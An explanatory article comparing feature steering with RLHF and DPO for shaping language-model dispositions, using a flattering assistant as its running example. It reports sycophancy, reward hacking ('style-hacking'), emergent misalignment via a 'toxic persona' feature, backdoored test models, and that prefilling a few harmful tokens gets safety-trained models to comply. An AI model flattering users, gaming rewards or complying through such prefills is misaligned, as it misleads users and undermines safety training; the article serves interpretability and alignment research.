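# Feature steering and RLHF: two ways to control a language model's dispositions

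## Two ways to change what a model tends to do

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its weights, billions of numbers set during training, determine how likely each possible continuation is. Developers who want a different kind of answer usually change the weights by training the model further on judgements of its outputs, most often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Feature steering changes the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights, by strengthening or weakening a pattern that researchers have linked to a concept or a tendency. Both methods influence what a model tends to do, and since 2023 researchers have been asking how far steering could replace RLHF.

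Suppose a company runs an assistant that agrees with its users too readily. It praises a weak business plan, and it drops a correct answer as soon as a user objects. Researchers call this sycophancy. The company wants to reduce it without making the assistant argue with users who are right or turn cold towards someone who came for encouragement.

Sycophancy is a disposition, meaning a tendency that shows across many prompts, so one good answer is weak evidence about it. The model draws each token from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce a frank answer on one run and a flattering one on the next. The prompt may also have put little pressure on the model to flatter. A user who asks whether a sum is right exerts less pressure than one who mentions her doctorate and her pride in the result. Agreement by itself does not show sycophancy, because users are often right. To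 measure the disposition, a tester has to hold the facts fixed, vary what the user believes or hopes, and count how often the answer changes.

### Training on comparisons

A model can learn something without acting on it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A good model should be able to recognize the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers. Preference training changes which of its possible answers a model tends to give.

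RLHF usually begins with a model that developers have already fine-tuned on examples of good answers. The model produces two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. For the sycophantic assistant, one answer might admire the business plan while the other points out that its costs exceed its income. A reward model, often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, then learns to score answers so that its scores reproduce the human choices. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

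P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives about 73%.

The last stage trains the language model against those scores. Its objective is

maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π_θ ‖ π_ref )

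where π_θ is the model in training, with weights θ, and π_ref is the starting model. E stands for the average over prompts and over the answers that π_θ itself produces. The KL divergence measures how far the two models have drifted apart: it is the average of log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) over the answers of the model in training, and it is zero when the two assign the same probabilities. The number β sets the price of drifting.

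That price does real work. The reward model learned from answers close to those of the starting model, and far away from them its scores mean little. Without the penalty, training could push the language model towards text that scores well for no good reason, or collapse its variety onto a few high-scoring answers. The effect of β is easiest to see in the exact solution of the objective:

π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

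with Z(x) there to make the probabilities sum to one. Take two answers that start out equally likely, and let one score a single point higher. With β = 1, the optimal model favours it by about 2.7 to 1. With β = 0.1 the ratio is roughly 22,000 to 1.

Nobody can compute Z(x), which sums over every possible answer, so developers approach the solution with a reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimization (PPO), that samples answers from the model throughout training. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with that loop. Solving the formula above for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log( π∗(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels, and Rafailov and colleagues arrive at a loss that needs no separate reward model:

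L_DPO = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

In this formula, y_w is the answer the person preferred and y_l is the one they rejected. E is now an average over a fixed collection of such pairs, and π_θ, π_ref, β and σ are as before. Each logarithm measures how much the answer's probability has risen or fallen since training began. At the start both are zero, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls only to about 0.63, so further training can still reduce it substantially.

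Each training step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, giving the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. Without this weighting, training could make the model's text degenerate. The loss has no separate KL term because the constraint enters through π_ref, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. In the original experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF at sentiment control, summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

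Neither objective contains a term for sycophancy. The company can reduce it only through the comparisons it collects, which also reflect everything else the judges liked, including length, tone and confidence. If the judges prefer flattering answers, the same training makes the assistant more flattering.

### Changing the activations

Steering changes the numbers inside a network as it runs. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, and each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token an activation. In GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, an activation has 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, the model converts the list into probabilities for the next token. If an experimenter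 adds something to the stream partway through the stack, it becomes part of the input to every later layer.

The basic operation is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation, v is the steering vector (a direction in the same space), and α is the steering strength. A positive α moves the activation along v, a negative α moves it the opposite way, and α = 0 leaves the model unchanged.

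This is useful only if some directions correspond to concepts. The linear representation hypothesis is the working assumption that a network encodes concepts as directions in its activation space. Such a direction is called a feature. If a model has a feature for flattering praise, the length of the activation along that direction measures how strongly the concept is present at a given token.

A space of 1,600 dimensions has room for only 1,600 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model clearly represents more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models fit in the extra concepts by using directions that are almost at right angles. Allowing small overlaps greatly increases the number of available directions, but it also causes interference, since a reading of one feature includes a little of the features that overlap with it. The network can tolerate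 this interference as long as only a few features are active at a time. Overlaps also affect steering, because adding αv shifts the activation by α(v·u) along any other unit direction u that is not exactly at right angles to v.

Superposition also means that nobody can read the features off the individual numbers in an activation. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that tries to recover them. It has two layers. The encoder turns an activation x into a long list of feature strengths f₁(x), f₂(x) and so on, none of them negative. The decoder tries to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum,

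x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant vector. Training minimises the average of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

in which the left-hand part punishes poor reconstruction and the right-hand part punishes the use of many features at once, with λ setting the balance. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to look for. People, or other language models, label the features afterwards by examining the texts that activate them.

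Anthropic ran the largest early test of the method. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token, and these explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest SAE, 65% of the features never became active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves around 12 million in use. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were still orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in the model.

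They steered the model by clamping a feature, which means holding its strength at a chosen value c whatever the text. This is the same addition as before, where v is the feature's direction and α is c minus the strength the feature would otherwise have had at that token.

### From word pairs to the Golden Gate Bridge

Steering is older than sparse autoencoders. Researchers in computer vision had long shifted image generators along a direction that corresponded to smiles, and several groups had perturbed the activations of language models, often running a new optimisation for each vector. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) showed that a vector could be made from two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", without optimisation. Its method, activation addition, records the model's activations for each prompt at one layer and subtracts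 one set from the other. It then multiplies the difference by a coefficient and adds the result to the residual stream while the model processes a user's prompt. With the "Love" minus "Hate" vector, the model continued "I hate you because" with a declaration of affection.

The same group steered GPT-2-XL with a vector for weddings. At the best layer, more than 90% of the completions mentioned weddings, against about 2% without steering. Steering had a more modest effect on toxic language. In OPT, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, it lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 but raised a measure of disfluency from 8.9 to 13.8. Turner and colleagues deliberately left fine-tuning out of the comparison because they considered it a heavier kind of intervention, so their results do not show how steering compares with training.

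Later in 2023, Zou, Phan and colleagues gave the wider field its name in *Representation Engineering* and applied it to traits that matter for safety, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) divides the work into reading, where researchers locate a representation by contrasting pairs of inputs, and control, where they modify it to change the output.

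With contrasted prompts, the experimenter picks a concept and then builds a vector for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead produces millions of directions at once, and the experimenter searches among them. Templeton and colleagues found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When they clamped it to ten times its highest observed value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Raising a feature for errors in code led the model to report an error in a correct program, and lowering it led the model to ignore a real one.

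In May 2024 Anthropic put the bridge version online for 24 hours. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, gives some of its answers. The model recommended spending ten dollars on the bridge toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024), in a blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, reports that he asked for names for a pet pelican and that the first suggestion was "Golden Gate". Several newer generations have since replaced that model, but it remains the best-known example of feature steering. It is also an example of poor control, because the bridge turned up in answers to almost everything. The company with the sycophantic assistant needs a change that appears only where users seek agreement.

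Claude 3 Sonnet had features closer to that company's problem: one for sycophantic praise, one for sarcastic praise, and one for "me too" empathy. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt in which a user claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses". The unmodified model replied that the saying was old and well known. With the sycophantic-praise feature clamped to five times its maximum, it called the user "an unmatched genius". This is good evidence that the feature is causally linked to flattery. It is less useful to the company, which needs to remove sycophancy from a model, because the experiment added it to one that had answered frankly. The experiment also used only one prompt. The researchers wrote that they had shown features to be plausibly useful for safety, but had not shown that any actually was.

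### What steering might offer

Anthropic contrasted the bridge demonstration with fine-tuning, which turns one black box into another, and called steering "a precise, surgical change". If steering works as hoped, a developer who has found the right direction could reduce flattery without collecting thousands of comparisons that also reflect the judges' taste in length and tone. Undoing the change would only require setting α back to zero. A company can also return to its old weights after RLHF, but it then loses everything else the training run achieved. Since a feature comes with the texts that activate it, other people could examine what the developer had adjusted and by how much, which they can't do with a table of changed weights.

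Results since then have been uneven. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reported mixed findings from a test of 29 features. On AxBench, a 2025 steering benchmark, SAE features did poorly against simple baselines. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that with better selection and labelling, SAE features come close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute.

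Whether steering can replace any part of preference training depends on three things that a demonstration cannot settle: whether it changes a disposition as reliably as training does across prompts that nobody tried beforehand, what it damages in the model's knowledge, fluency or other traits, and whether it still works when a developer adjusts many features together. Adding a hundred vectors to the stream is no harder than adding one, but a hundred features form 4,950 pairs, and any pair can interact.

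## What preference training changes inside a model

Suppose the company collects its comparisons, runs DPO and finds that the assistant now flatters users half as often. The DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of answers, not on how the network computes them, so training may have erased whatever produced the flattery, or left it in place and made it less likely to activate. The difference matters when choosing between training and steering, because if preference training mostly turns existing parts of a model up or down, a developer who knew which parts could adjust them directly.

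### Toxic neurons that survive DPO

Much of the evidence concerns neurons. Each transformer layer contains a block called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), made up of several thousand neurons, and in simplified form the block computes

MLP(h) = Σ mᵢ(h) vᵢ, with mᵢ(h) = g(kᵢ · h)

Neuron i compares the activation h with its own key vector kᵢ. The function g turns the result into a strength, which is close to zero when the match is clearly negative. The neuron then adds its value vector vᵢ, scaled by this strength, to the residual stream, so it works rather like a steering vector that the text switches on.

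Lee, Bai and colleagues used this picture in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) to examine what DPO does to toxic language in GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters). They trained a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input, to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. The probe gave them a direction for toxicity, and they looked for neurons whose value vectors pointed the same way. Several of those vectors raised the probability of swear words and insults. They then ran DPO on roughly 24,000 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, and the model's average toxicity score fell from about 0.45 to 0.21.

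DPO hardly changed the toxic value vectors. Instead, small weight changes across the network shifted the activations away from the region where the toxic neurons fire. If a prompt's activations match a neuron's key with a score of 0.5, a shift of −0.8 along that key lowers the score to −0.3, and the neuron barely fires even though its own weights have not changed. Lee and colleagues checked this by multiplying the keys of seven toxic neurons by ten, so that a much weaker match would activate them. Toxicity returned to roughly its level before DPO.

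Later work also found that DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place, but that quieting them explains little of the improvement. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2025), Yang, Sondej and colleagues studied four models of up to 8 billion parameters and attributed between 2.5% and 24% of the effect to the toxic neurons. The rest came from slight changes in the firing of neurons throughout the network, which either reduced their output in the toxic direction or increased their output against it. The team then imitated those changes by editing activations, without changing the weights, and reported a larger drop in toxicity than DPO achieved, with no loss of fluency. Editing activations can therefore replace preference training in at least one case, though a favourable one, because a probe can find a direction for toxic language fairly easily and a classifier can score the result.

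### Refusals and the first few tokens

Safety training has a similar weakness, in that its effect is concentrated at the start of an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared a safety-trained model with its base model at each token of answers to harmful requests. Their predictions differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less after that. A base model also behaved almost as safely as a trained one if the researchers began its answer with a refusal such as "I cannot". The base model could already continue a refusal, and training mainly made the model start one.

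Conversely, when Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat, a safety-trained model from Meta, complied with about 42% of the requests. With ten tokens it complied with about half. They reduced those rates to below 5% by adding training examples in which an answer starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The shallowness therefore came from the training data, and preference training can affect later parts of an answer if the examples cover them.

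*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model will refuse it. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful requests barely changed their internal representation of those requests as harmful, so a loss of refusals doesn't show that a model has lost the concept of harm.

### How much fine-tuning builds anew

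These studies each follow one behaviour. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) makes a broader comparison, tracking neurons through the whole training history of two open models, OLMoE and Instella. Mixture-of-experts models divide their MLPs into blocks called experts and use only some of them for each token. The study ranks neurons by importance at successive checkpoints and correlates the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the ranking did not change.

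Most of the change after pretraining happened during supervised fine-tuning, when a model imitates examples of good answers. The median correlation for that stage was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. For the later stages, including DPO, the medians were above 0.997, so preference optimisation kept the existing structure. The small changes DPO made in Instella also varied from text to text, with a median correlation of only 0.15 between the changes on different texts. But the measure shows which neurons matter, and a model can change its behaviour substantially while using the same neurons, as GPT-2 medium did.

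In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, from Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached the related conclusion that fine-tuning reuses neuron functions from pretraining. They compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model. They tested models with known flaws, including some with backdoors, where a trigger in the prompt sets off the bad behaviour, and some that had acquired a trait from another model through seemingly unrelated data, which is called subliminal learning. The comparison let them find neurons behind the trained behaviour and build methods for auditing a model from its weights.

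They also examined models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

The case for reuse depends on being able to say what a neuron does. The companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describes a neuron by what it adds to the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron adds the name "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when that neuron fires had missed the name. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

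Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious about this kind of work. Commenting on separate work on neurons in GPT-2 XL, he worried that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026). Researchers also deliberately put flaws in the models used in the fine-tuning comparison, so extending the result to ordinary RLHF is plausible but remains an inference.

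Before-and-after comparisons like these must also account for random variation, because two training runs on the same data produce somewhat different models if their random seeds differ. Most studies compare one base model with one trained model, so they cannot measure this variation. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) counts a change only if it is larger than the variation between repeated runs, and finds that supervised fine-tuning does produce reproducible changes by this standard. The earlier work it reviews is a reason for caution about artificial test models, because narrow fine-tuning leaves traces strong enough to reveal the subject of the training data even on random text. Mixing in ordinary pretraining data largely removes these traces.

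Behaviour and representation may also change at different speeds. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slow drift in representations. Part of its analysis uses a toy model in which an encoder extracts the relevant hidden cause from a text and only a final linear layer learns. Fine-tuning changes the toy model's predictions, while its representation stays fixed by assumption. The toy model therefore can't establish what happens in large networks, but it does show that a change in output is not enough to infer a change in representation.

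### A persona feature in GPT-4o

OpenAI gave the most direct demonstration that training can change a broad disposition through a feature the model already has. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reported that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with hidden security flaws, began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Later that year, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI investigated the cause in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*.

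Researchers produced several misaligned versions of GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on insecure code or on bad advice in a single field, such as health or car repair. They ran an SAE on the original and fine-tuned models, using the same prompts, and ranked its features by the increase in their average strength. Because an increase alone does not show causation, they then steered with the highest-ranked features one at a time. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment activated on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features whose strength changed were related to sarcasm and satire.

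Adding the toxic-persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made such answers rarer. These results are much stronger evidence than the single prompt about "Stop and smell the roses". They also suggest that training on bad code affects behavior so widely because one way to make a model more likely to write bad code is to make it more likely to act like a bad adviser in general.

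OpenAI fine-tuned the insecure-code model on correct code, and its measured misalignment returned to zero after 30 training steps, or 120 examples. Good data from a different field than the original bad data also helped. Developers can therefore repair such a model with little data, but the repair may not last, because a few examples may also be enough to bring the misalignment back.

Most of these models learned by imitating examples, without comparisons. But the team also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by training a reasoning model with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. Some of its written reasoning then referred to a "bad boy" persona.

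### From a behaviour back to the preference pairs

When preference training shifts a disposition the wrong way, the cause lies somewhere among hundreds of thousands of comparisons. Goodfire, an interpretability company, looked for such causes in the training of Olmo 3, an open model from the research institute Ai2. Ai2 publishes the model's intermediate checkpoints and its preference dataset, Dolci, so Goodfire could change one part of the training pipeline and measure the effect.

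Preference training improved Olmo's general abilities, but it also made the model more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user asked for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Ai2 reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced part of this change to particular pairs in Dolci, in which the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer discouraged compliance. Goodfire then tested changes to the data meant to reduce the problem while keeping the general improvements.

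Predictive data debugging estimates which behaviours a dataset will strengthen before a full training run. It also revealed a shift that nobody had thought to test for. Preference training had made Olmo more likely to comply with a cluster of fan-fiction prompts for scenes in which characters relaxing in a pond pass gas and kill the fish. The company with the sycophantic assistant could use the same method to look for pairs in which the judges preferred the flattering answer. Removing those pairs would correct the training data, which steering does not change.

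### Preference training through a dictionary of features

Tracing a change back to the training data shows which comparisons caused it, but not which features it works through. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) tried to make those features visible by forcing preference training to act through an SAE. Their method is called Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL).

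They start from Gemma-2-2B-it or Gemma-2-9B-it, two open models that Google had already trained to follow instructions, and freeze all the weights. A ready-made SAE, also frozen, turns the layer 12 activation x into a list of feature strengths f. The SAE has about 65,000 features for the smaller model and 16,000 for the larger.

A small trainable network, the adapter, reads the same activation and decides how much to change each feature:

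v = sign(z) · max( |z| − τ, 0 ), where z = W_a x + b_a

The calculation runs separately for each feature. W_a, b_a and the thresholds τ are the only numbers that training changes. A positive entry in v strengthens a feature and a negative one weakens it, while anything within the threshold leaves the feature alone. The model then continues from the activation

x′ = x + D( max(f + v, 0) ) − D(f)

in which D is the SAE's decoder. Subtracting D(f) preserves whatever part of the activation the SAE had failed to capture. If the adapter does nothing, x′ equals x.

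The adapter learns from UltraFeedback, a standard set of preference pairs, here in a version with scores from a reward model. Despite the method's name, training does not sample fresh answers. It uses simple preference optimization (SimPO), a relative of DPO with the loss

L = −E[ log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ ) ]

Here x is again the prompt, π is the model together with its adapter, and |y| is the length of an answer in tokens. Training pushes the preferred answer's average log-probability per token above that of the rejected one by a margin that γ sets. An added penalty on the size of v keeps the number of steered features small. After training, the adapter changed an average of 95 features per token in the 2B model and 58 in the 9B model.

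Ferrao and colleagues compared the result with the unmodified models and with models trained with ordinary SimPO on all their weights. MMLU tests general knowledge, TruthfulQA tests resistance to common misconceptions, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. All three scores are percentages.

| Model | Version | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | Preference loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B-it | Unmodified | 30.11 | 55.77 | 53.45 | 6.99 |
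| | Full SimPO | 50.28 | 61.35 | 4.40 | 2.19 |
| | FSRL | 41.95 | 56.10 | 7.05 | 2.58 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Unmodified | 33.86 | 61.02 | 75.73 | 6.09 |
| | Full SimPO | 58.24 | 59.40 | 77.78 | 2.74 |
| | FSRL | 43.69 | 62.08 | 0.00 | 2.46 |

On preference loss, steering at one layer comes close to full training in the small model and beats it in the larger one. But steering also cut the share of mathematics problems the 9B model solved from three in four to none, whereas full SimPO did not lower its score. The MMLU gains are somewhat suspect, because the unmodified models' low scores probably reflect trouble with the answer format more than missing knowledge. Guessing among the four options would score 25%, and Google reported about 71% for the pretrained 9B model.

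Open-ended writing also collapsed. In AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares answers with those of a reference system, the 9B model's win rate fell from 34.71% to 0.20%. Some of the smaller model's answers ran words together without spaces. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that the adapter pushed style features to extreme values because SimPO has no KL penalty. The first version of the paper called FSRL comparable with current RLHF methods. The latest version presents it as a diagnostic tool and says it is not meant to compete with full fine-tuning.

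A language model sorted the SAE's features by their descriptions. It labelled features "alignment" if they concerned topics such as honesty, ethics and flattery, and "style" if they concerned things such as punctuation, lists and headings. In the 2B model, style features rose from about 19% of the active features to about 50%, while alignment features fell from about 23% to 13%. The 9B model showed the same pattern.

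To test whether the features the adapter used often also mattered, the researchers switched off its changes to one group at a time. Removing the changes to alignment features raised the 2B model's loss from 2.58 to 2.63, while removing the changes to style features raised it to 5.12. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much. For the 9B model, the paper gives this ratio as both "nearly 6" and 4.83, and its reported losses imply about 5.5. Even if every misclassified feature contributed nothing, the ratio would stay above 21 for the 2B model and above 3 for the 9B model. Ferrao and colleagues call this reliance on style "style-hacking", a form of reward hacking in which a model improves its score through presentation.

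They then trained new adapters that could not change style features. In the 2B model, TruthfulQA improved from 56.10% to 60.13%, but the preference loss was much worse, at 3.90. In the 9B model, TruthfulQA hardly changed and GSM8K recovered from zero to 18.57%. The win rate rose to 5.57%, still far below the original 34.71%.

How much this reveals about ordinary preference training depends on whether the adapter and full fine-tuning reduce the loss in the same way. The 9B results suggest they may not, because full SimPO reached a similar loss and kept its mathematical ability. An adapter confined to one layer and one dictionary may rely on style because it can change little else. The sorting of features is also rough. Its agreement with a human judge ranged from 0.45 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect, and the features that the adapter amplified most in the 9B model included French computer terms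 and medical statistics. Still, the experiment shows that this preference data can heavily reward presentation. A company that collects comparisons to reduce flattery should therefore check whether its judges are responding to tidy formatting.

### A steering vector stored as a bias

FSRL trains a set of steering instructions with a preference loss, which blurs the line between the two methods. The algebra blurs it further. Many layers in a neural network compute Wa + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b, the bias, is a constant vector that the layer adds whatever the input. Suppose such a layer writes to the residual stream, and a developer wants to add αv to the stream at that point for every token. The developer can replace the bias with

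b′ = b + αv

and remove the steering code. The layer now outputs Wa + b + αv, so every later layer receives exactly the input that it would have received under steering, and the two models give identical probabilities. Where an architecture has no bias at that point, as in many recent models, the developer has to add one. The steering vector has become a few thousand numbers in the weight file.

*BitFit* (Ben Zaken et al., 2021) showed that training only the biases of BERT, an earlier language model, came close to full fine-tuning on several tasks with modest amounts of data. A steering vector computed by contrasting frank and flattering answers can be stored in the same place in the model file as a trained bias. Training adjusts the bias to lower a loss, while a researcher picks the vector because its direction seems to represent flattery. Because a vector can have the same effect as a weight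 change, preventative steering adds an unwanted trait's vector during fine-tuning so that the weights need not learn the trait.

For steering that depends on the text, a bias is no longer enough. Ferrao and colleagues show that near any given activation, as long as no feature crosses a threshold, FSRL's change has the form

x′ = (I + A)x + c

where I is the identity matrix, A is a matrix and c a constant vector. A following layer with weights W then computes Wx′ = (W + WA)x + Wc, which amounts to a change of WA in the weights and Wc in the bias. A constant steering vector is the special case where A is zero. The rank of A, meaning the number of independent directions it can act on, is at most the number of steered features. The change therefore resembles a LoRA update, which adds a low-rank matrix to the weights.

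This equivalence holds only locally, because LoRA adds the same matrix for every prompt, while A and c in FSRL change whenever a different set of features crosses its thresholds. Across many prompts, the FSRL adapter switches among many small updates, and one fixed LoRA matrix at the next layer cannot in general reproduce them all. Clamping also varies with the input, because the amount it adds depends on how strong the feature already is at that token. Adding a constant cannot implement a rule that steers only when a user seeks approval, because the rule needs some computation to detect that situation.

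A single vector cannot reproduce most of what preference training does. Ferrao and colleagues averaged the difference between the activations of preferred and rejected answers over 1,000 UltraFeedback samples and added the result to the 2B model at every token. The best such vector lowered the preference loss from 6.99 to 5.39, while the adapter reached 2.58. Under the SimPO formula with the paper's settings (β = 10, γ = 5), a model that assigned both answers in every pair the same per-token likelihood would have a loss of about 5.01, which is still lower than the vector's. A vector trained directly on the loss might have done better, but the comparison did not include one. However, a linear probe at the same layer distinguished preferred from rejected answers with only 54.75% accuracy, which suggests that no single direction at that layer represents "the better answer".

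## Finding a feature that controls the behaviour

Sycophancy is a much narrower target than "the better answer", which may have no single direction. The company with the flattering assistant can look for a sycophancy direction by contrasting examples, searching a dictionary of features, training a vector on its comparisons, or going through the model's own neurons. These methods need different amounts of data and human judgement. Any of them can find a direction that accompanies flattery without influencing it, so the company has to test its candidate by steering with it.

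### Subtracting averages

The simplest method needs two sets of texts, one that shows the trait and one that does not. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Suppose an activation had only three numbers, and the averages were (2, 1, 0) over flattering answers and (0, 1, 1) over frank ones. Then v = (2, 0, −1). Its length is √5, about 2.24, and dividing v by its length gives the unit vector v̂ ≈ (0.89, 0, −0.45). Researchers often normalise vectors this way so that a given steering strength moves the activation the same distance whichever vector they use. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) also reverses a vector's direction where necessary, so that a larger reading always goes with more of the concept.

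To read a new activation, the researcher projects it onto v̂. For h = (1.5, 3, 0.5), the projection is

h · v̂ = (2 × 1.5 − 0.5) / √5 ≈ 1.12

The two averages project to 1.79 and −0.45, with a midpoint of 0.67. This activation projects to 1.12, so it lies on the flattering side. Subtracting one unit of v̂ moves it to about (0.61, 3, 0.95) and lowers the projection to 0.12, on the frank side. The second number is the largest, but it does not affect the projection because it is the same in both averages.

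That zero in v depends on how the company chose its examples. If the second number measures agreement with the user, it is zero in v only when the flattering and frank answers agree with users equally often. If every frank answer had contradicted its user, the frank average might have been (0, 0, 1), and v would have been (2, 1, −1). Subtracting that vector would make the assistant disagree more with everyone, including users who are right. Averaging cancels random variation between texts but keeps every consistent difference between the sets, so most of the work goes into matching the sets.

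Multiple-choice questions make matched pairs easier to build, because both answers follow the same text. Researchers call the method contrastive activation addition (CAA) when they average over many such pairs. The post *SAE features for refusal and sycophancy steering vectors* builds a sycophancy vector from questions in an Anthropic dataset, by taking the difference between answers that flatter the user's stated views and answers that do not. Layer 20 seemed to give the best vectors, judging from a reading of the results. Taking the difference cancels out the topic of each question, but picking an option is very different from praising a business plan over several paragraphs.

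### Persona vectors from a written description

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automated the writing of contrasting examples. Its pipeline takes only a trait's name and a plain-language description, and generates prompts that elicit opposite behaviours, such as sycophantic and non-sycophantic answers. It records the model's activations during each kind of answer, and the difference between the two sets of activations is the persona vector. Anthropic applied the pipeline to two open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mainly for sycophancy, evil and hallucination (making up facts), with further experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

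When the researchers added the sycophancy vector, the models began to flatter their users. The researchers also wrote system prompts, the instructions that precede a conversation, to encourage or discourage a trait to different degrees. The strength of the persona vector before the model began its answer predicted how much the answer would show the trait. The researchers could therefore use the same vector to measure the disposition and to change it.

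With this pipeline, the company's main task is to write a good description. If the description does not distinguish insincere praise from ordinary warmth, the generated examples probably won't either, and the vector will contain some of both. The company's assistant also flatters people who don't ask for it. A vector made from deliberately elicited flattery may miss some of this behaviour, so the test prompts should come from ordinary use.

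### The Recursive Feature Machine

Difference of means gives every example equal weight. Another approach is to train a predictor that distinguishes the two sets and then ask which direction its predictions depend on most. The Recursive Feature Machine (RFM) does this with kernel ridge regression, a flexible method of fitting a function f that takes an activation and outputs a score close to 1 if the concept is present and close to 0 if not. It then computes

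M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

over the n activations hᵢ in the training set. The gradient ∇f(hᵢ) is the direction in which the score rises fastest from hᵢ. If f depended on one direction alone, every gradient would lie along it, and M would recover that direction exactly. In practice the machine refits f so that differences along the important directions count for more, recomputes M, and repeats. The steering vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the score changes most on average. If v is an eigenvector then so is −v, so the researcher has to use the labels to decide which way it should point.

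Daniel Beaglehole, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and two colleagues used the RFM to steer language models in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), which *Science* published in February 2026. They tested 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, personas, experts in academic fields, and "topophiles", people who love a particular place. UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements* (2026) reports that finding and steering a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one A100 graphics processor. Most preference training uses far more data.

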